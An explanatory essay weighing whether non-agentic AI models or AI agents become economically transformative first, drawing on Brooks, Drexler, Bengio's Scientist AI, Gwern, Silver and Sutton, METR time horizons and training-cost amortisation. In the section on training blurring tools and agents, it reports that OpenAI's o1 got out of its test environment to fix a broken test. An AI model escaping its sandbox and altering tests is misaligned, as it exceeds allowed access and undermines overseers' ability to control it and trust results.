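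Some of this is open to doubt. Sight and the remaining feeling in her hand were enough for the woman to light the match slowly, though she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. OpenAI's hand learned to turn a block without touch sensors, though it usually dropped the block long before a simulated hand would have. Brooks's history also overstates the need for specialised processing. He points to convolutional networks, which copy a feature of animal vision, but since 2020 image models with much less built-in structure have done as well given enough training data.

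The most practical reply is to add the missing sensors. Brooks himself cites an MIT device that lets a person operate a robot hand fixed parallel to their own. The person feels the resistance in the robot's joints while its touch sensors record what happens. Weeks after his essay appeared in September 2025, Figure announced a robot and said its fingertips could detect a weight of three grams.

The household results don't settle the argument, because touch matters least in many of the tasks. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by pinching and pulling, with an accuracy of one to three centimetres, and can see whether it has a good grip. This doesn't explain as easily how π0.7 also makes espresso, since a person relies partly on feel to lock the filter into the machine. A better test would be one of Holson's other suggestions, such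 as hanging up a shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button.

If Brooks is right, a company has to choose the right sensors before it deploys a fleet of robots. It could run 1,000 robots with insensitive fingers for a year, record 667 years of experience, and then find that the data lacked the signal the robots needed to handle buttons. It would have to fit better fingers and start recording again.

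## Whether non-agentic models come first

A company that trains a language model can't fit it with the wrong fingers, because people have already recorded its data. This advantage is the main reason to think that non-agentic models could transform the economy before generally competent agents do. But that conclusion can mean at least three things:

1. Non-agentic models become highly capable before agents do.
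2. Non-agentic models become able to transform the economy before agents do.
3. Non-agentic models transform the economy without anyone turning them into agents.

Suppose a model could answer any question in chemistry as well as the best chemist. It would be highly capable, but it could transform the chemical industry only if the industry lacked good answers, rather than laboratories or factories. Even if good answers were enough, new factories would take years to build. During those years, a company could connect the model to laboratory robots and let it run its own experiments. Much of the transformation would then be the work of an agent, although people could have achieved it with the answers alone.

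### Where good answers might be enough

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, shows how far prediction can go in one field. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over half a century, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold makes these predictions without pursuing a goal over many steps.

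AlphaFold hasn't transformed the economy, partly because knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of developing a drug. To take invented numbers, suppose a drug needs three years of choosing molecules, planning and analysis, and seven years of laboratory work and trials. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that this part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If a model did the three years of thinking instantly, the drug would still take seven years, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

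But better answers could also change which drugs go into trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a model could raise the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. The case that answers alone could transform a field is strongest where, as here, people can already act but often choose the wrong thing to do.

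In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a much broader model called comprehensive AI services. A service does a particular job, such as translating a document, and stops when it has finished. A translation system might use deep knowledge of history, law and chemistry, but only to translate the text it is given. Drexler expects developers to automate the work of creating such services one task at a time. Some systems would work out what a client wants and ask about anything unclear. Others would suggest designs, build and test them, monitor the finished product and collect feedback for the next version. Since AI research also consists of tasks, better services would speed up the development of still better ones. The whole collection could eventually provide any service people asked for, although no single system in it could do everything. Drexler therefore expects high-level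 services to exist before general agents, and thinks the agents would then add little of value.

However, Drexler's services include self-driving cars and other agents with limited jobs. He is mainly distinguishing limited tasks from open-ended goals, rather than answering questions from taking actions. His account could therefore be right even if millions of driving and programming agents transformed the economy. He also warns that connected services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody had planned.

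Drexler's expectations about specialisation have proved less accurate. He thought it implausible that reinforcement learning on a single system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving, and expected developers to combine specialised components instead. Pretraining has since produced single models that can converse, translate and program, though developers still connect them to search engines and other tools. His follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, takes language models into account and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

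Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, stay closer to pure prediction. Their proposed Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. If several theories fit the data, the system should take all of them into account:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

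Bengio and colleagues argue that the Scientist AI's predictions are enough to design experiments, without a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose two theories of why a battery fails are equally likely. One predicts that heating will crack the battery in 90 per cent of tests, and the other predicts 10 per cent. Before the test, the battery is equally likely to crack or not, so the uncertainty about the result is one bit. If we knew which theory was right, the uncertainty would be H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the test provides an average of 0.53 bits about which theory is right. A test for which the theories predict 60 and 40 per cent provides only 0.03 bits. The Scientist AI would supply the percentages, this simple calculation would rank the tests, and a chemist would run the most informative one.

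A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, as an election forecast might. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that training rewards predictions only for matching the evidence, never for their effects after deployment. Bengio's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a proof that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof assumes, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce. Because the proof is about safety, it gives no reason to expect the Scientist AI to be as capable as the leading models.

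It also doesn't prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate program allows the installation only if the risks are below set limits. Someone could also turn the predictor itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for technical and legal safeguards against it.

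"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" presents the Scientist AI as something people should build, not as a forecast of what will come first. It argues that competition for profit and military advantage is pushing developers towards agents. If so, non-agentic models could be capable of transforming science without agents, but developers may build agents before that happens.

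### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the pressure to turn tools into agents will be hard to resist. A "tool" here is a non-agentic model whose answers people check and carry out. His economic argument is that people want results more than advice. For example, a driver with good directions still has to drive, and would usually rather be driven there.

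The person can also become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a programming model could finish a task in an hour by running 500 commands. If somebody takes 20 seconds to approve each one, the approvals add almost three hours. Waiting for a person does much more harm in financial trading, where a few microseconds matter.

People may not improve the results either. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later they mainly chose between the programs' suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

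Drexler answers that speed matters less for strategic decisions. A company choosing where to build a factory can spend a week comparing a model's suggestions, and has good reason to do so because a mistake would be expensive. This is convincing for large decisions, but most office work consists of small ones. A company might keep people in charge of strategy and still let agents do nearly everything else.

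Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and computations learns more from them. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and we want to find it to within about one degree. A model that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests. A system that chooses the temperatures can start at 500 degrees, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. It needs about ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε if they are random and to log(1/ε) if they are well chosen.

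He adds that an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it works like a tool. So the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, if it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

But many of Gwern's examples aren't agents in the ordinary sense. He counts a network as choosing actions when it concentrates on part of an image or spends longer on a difficult question, but such a network can still do nothing more than answer when asked. The temperature example doesn't require an agent either, because a non-agentic model could suggest the next temperature and a technician could run the test. This would take longer but would still need only ten tests.

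Gwern's comparison is also about which approach eventually does best, not which works first. He accepts that agents are harder to build, may need more data overall, and can take much more computation to train. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He expects people to prefer agents only if they aren't considerably worse, and for several years they were. His argument therefore fits well with non-agentic models becoming capable first. It mainly gives a reason to doubt that people will keep them non-agentic.

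A better non-agentic model may be easier to turn into an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if a model can already plan, then once somebody gives it the means to act, the resulting agent starts with all of its planning ability. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if a client asks a model for the best plan, the plan may well use the model itself as an agent, because it is one of the client's most useful resources.

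Training may also blur the distinction. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that models become more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Even training a model only to predict text can contribute, because people wrote most of that text while pursuing their own goals, so the model learns to imitate people pursuing goals. Gwern says the danger of agent-like behaviour from a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the role of an agent.

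### The limits of human data

Non-agentic models might also run out of useful things to learn before they can transform anything. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and point out that existing data can't contain undiscovered theorems or technologies. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

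Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, with a proof-checking program to determine whether they were valid. AlphaProof therefore got about a thousand times as many proofs from experience as from people.

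Silver and Sutton also want to reward models for the consequences of their advice. When an expert judges the advice before anyone has tried it, the model can't learn strategies the expert underrates. For a user who wants to get fitter, a network could instead combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a score, and the user's satisfaction could adjust how it combines them. This would loosen the limit set by human judgement, but some consequences take months to appear. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, and suggest that the wait for drug trials and other experiments may slow AI's self-improvement.

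The claim that imitation can't go far beyond people is less certain. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a model that only imitates human thinking could surpass people if many copies ran at once and exchanged information much faster than people can.

A model can also outperform the people it imitates. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it consistently played the move it predicted as most likely, it reached a rating of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so choosing the most likely move avoids many of them. But a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't clearly surpass them, and combining the moves of any number of beginners wouldn't produce play as strong as AlphaZero's.

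Human records can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read papers on how fish oil affects the blood and papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers is poor. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A language model trained on both groups of papers could make the same kind of connection without acting in the world, though someone would still have to run the trial.

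Human data can take a model somewhat beyond individual people, but probably not indefinitely far. This is a problem for the claim that non-agentic models can keep improving on existing data alone, but much less so for the claim that they come first, because transforming the economy may not require anything far beyond human ability. Millions of copies of a competent engineer would change the economy a great deal.

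Silver and Sutton's history of the field is much like Yao's, and it also supports the view that non-agentic models come first. They think the field lost something valuable when researchers moved from simulated games to models trained on human data, but they don't suggest that agents trained without human data would have become generally competent sooner.

### From answering to acting

The record since 2020 fits the first prediction well. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple programs when no agent had a comparable range. People started trying to turn these models into agents almost as soon as they could. Within weeks of GPT-3's release to outside developers in June 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it act on its own. It wasn't reliable enough to do much, and the results of such attempts remained poor for some years.

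GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much better at answering questions than at acting as an agent. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam, which people study for years to pass. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its 50 per cent time horizon at 3.5 minutes, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, and it would therefore fail at most tasks that take half an hour.

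By 2026 the difference was much smaller. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times that of GPT-4, which came out about three years earlier. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true figure might be close to 16 hours or much higher. Correcting a problem that METR found in its calculations in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In June, METR said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

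An agent with an even chance of completing a sixteen-hour task may not be able to replace a person for two working days. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can start. If the agent can't repair its mistakes, it will complete the project once in 32 attempts on average. METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related technical work, with clear goals and scores that a program can calculate. An agent that does well at them might still be unable to find out what a confused customer wants.

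Agents have done less well at ordinary computer use. OSWorld tests whether they can carry out tasks in normal programs, such as browsers and spreadsheets. When it appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12 per cent of its tasks, compared with 72 per cent for people. Agents later caught up with people on this test. OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor, was released in June 2026, and the best agent at release fully completed 20.6 per cent of its tasks. Partial scores, which give credit for some of the steps, shouldn't be compared with these completion rates. An agent that does nine of the ten steps needed to book a flight might earn 90 per cent of the credit without booking the flight.

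These results support the prediction that non-agentic models would become capable first, but they are evidence against a long lead. Within three years of GPT-4, developers had trained its successors to act as agents. Neither kind of system has yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is still unclear which will become transformative first. But transformation by purely non-agentic models is now less likely, because capable agents already exist.

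### When wasteful training pays

Agents became useful even though training them still takes far more experience than training a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel attributes this to amortisation, which spreads one training cost over every later use. He compares the model to a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person because, unlike a model, a person has a short career and can work on only one project at a time.

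The basic calculation is

cost per session = training cost / number of sessions + running cost

Suppose a company spends $200 million training an agent to handle questions about bills, and the agent handles 2 billion of them. Training then costs 10 cents per question. Training a person for the same job costs $50,000, and the person handles 50,000 questions in a career, or $1 per question. The agent's training costs 4,000 times as much as the person's in total, but a tenth as much per question.

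The result can change completely when a task is rare or its rules keep changing. The numbers in this table are invented, and running costs are low enough to ignore.

| Task | Training cost | Sessions before the training is out of date | Training cost per session | Price of a person per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about bills | $200 million | 2 billion | $0.10 | $5 |
| Closing an unusual type of pension fund | $2 million | 1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
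| Applying customs rules that change every year | $2 million | 40,000 | $50 | $500 |
| Applying customs rules that change every week | $2 million | about 770 | about $2,600 | $500 |

The two customs jobs have the same number of sessions per year. The second costs too much only because each round of training is useful for just a week. If training took a month, the agent would also be three or four weeks out of date by the time it started work.

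A developer can avoid some of this by giving the model the new rules to read instead of retraining it. Earlier training can also make a new task cheaper to learn. If an agent that already understood other pension funds needed only $100,000 of extra training, the cost of closing the unusual ones would fall from $2,000 to $100 per session. Spreading the training cost over many sessions therefore makes poor sample efficiency affordable for common work, but whether it is affordable for rare work depends largely on how much the agent can reuse from earlier training.

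Many copies of an agent also encounter rare events more often than a single copy would. Drexler describes a fleet of self-driving cars that pool their experience, so that N cars gather experience N times as fast and each bears 1/N of the training cost. An event that one car would meet once in a thousand years happens about once a year in a fleet of 1,000. If a car handles it badly and an engineer corrects the mistake, every car can benefit. But pooling helps only when the copies face similar situations. A company reorganising after its founder's death, for example, may learn little from other companies that have done the same.

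Competition could also make these agents less profitable. Patel cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, which he suspects is because other developers can train on the leading models' outputs. If the billing agent needed two years to handle its 2 billion sessions but a cheap rival appeared after four months, the company would have to recover its costs from about 330 million sessions. That would raise the training cost to 60 cents per session, which is still far below $5. The company with the pension agent would have almost no chance of making its money back.

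Patel thinks that many office jobs contain enough common tasks for this approach to be enormously valuable, and he cites the leading developers' revenue growth as evidence. But he doubts that it will be enough for jobs that regularly involve problems far from the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote in 2026. He says the developers plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers fix the poor sample efficiency. This could work, but research is full of problems that nobody has met before, so the plan depends on today's methods succeeding at the kind of work they do worst.

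Amortisation weakens the original argument, which is that we should expect agents later because they need a large amount of experience. For common tasks where attempts are quick and cheap, a developer can pay for that experience and recover the cost from users. Non-agentic models also benefit, but they need amortisation less because their data already exist, so it helps agents catch up.

### What the hybrid changes

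The original either/or combines two separate choices: whether a system learns from existing data or from interaction, and whether people use it to answer questions or to act. It pairs existing data with answering and interaction with acting, but developers have since tried other combinations.

| Training | Used to answer | Used to act |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly prediction of human data | GPT-3 answering a question | GPT-4 running commands in METR's tests |
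| Prediction, then reinforcement learning | A reasoning model solving a mathematics problem | A recent programming agent |
| Reinforcement learning from random parameters | Rare | DQN playing Atari games |

A reasoning model can use reinforcement learning to go beyond existing data, learning from millions of attempts at mathematics problems, and still only answer questions. GPT-4 learned mostly by prediction, but METR's software let it act as an agent. So evidence that reinforcement learning or pretraining works doesn't always show whether the resulting models will be agents.

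The programming agent is the strongest evidence against the original conclusion, because its starting point came from the same data that gave non-agentic models their lead. The original argument was right that an agent starting from random parameters would need an enormous amount of experience, but this is not a fair estimate for every agent.

The prediction about capability has held up well, since models trained on human data became broadly capable before any agent did, and agents trained from scratch have not overtaken them. The prediction about transformation is plausible mainly in a weaker form, in which the first transformative systems are built on pretrained models but may themselves be agents. The stronger form, in which models that only answer questions transform the whole economy, now requires an explanation of why companies would not turn those models into agents.

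In some fields, companies might still rely on non-agentic models for a long time. Pretraining can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs, but it doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether a patient recovers or a customer renews a contract. A hospital also can't let an agent learn by making thousands of fatal mistakes. A model that suggests diagnoses can be trained on old records, and a doctor still makes the decision, so it could be useful throughout medicine years before anyone can train an agent to run a ward.
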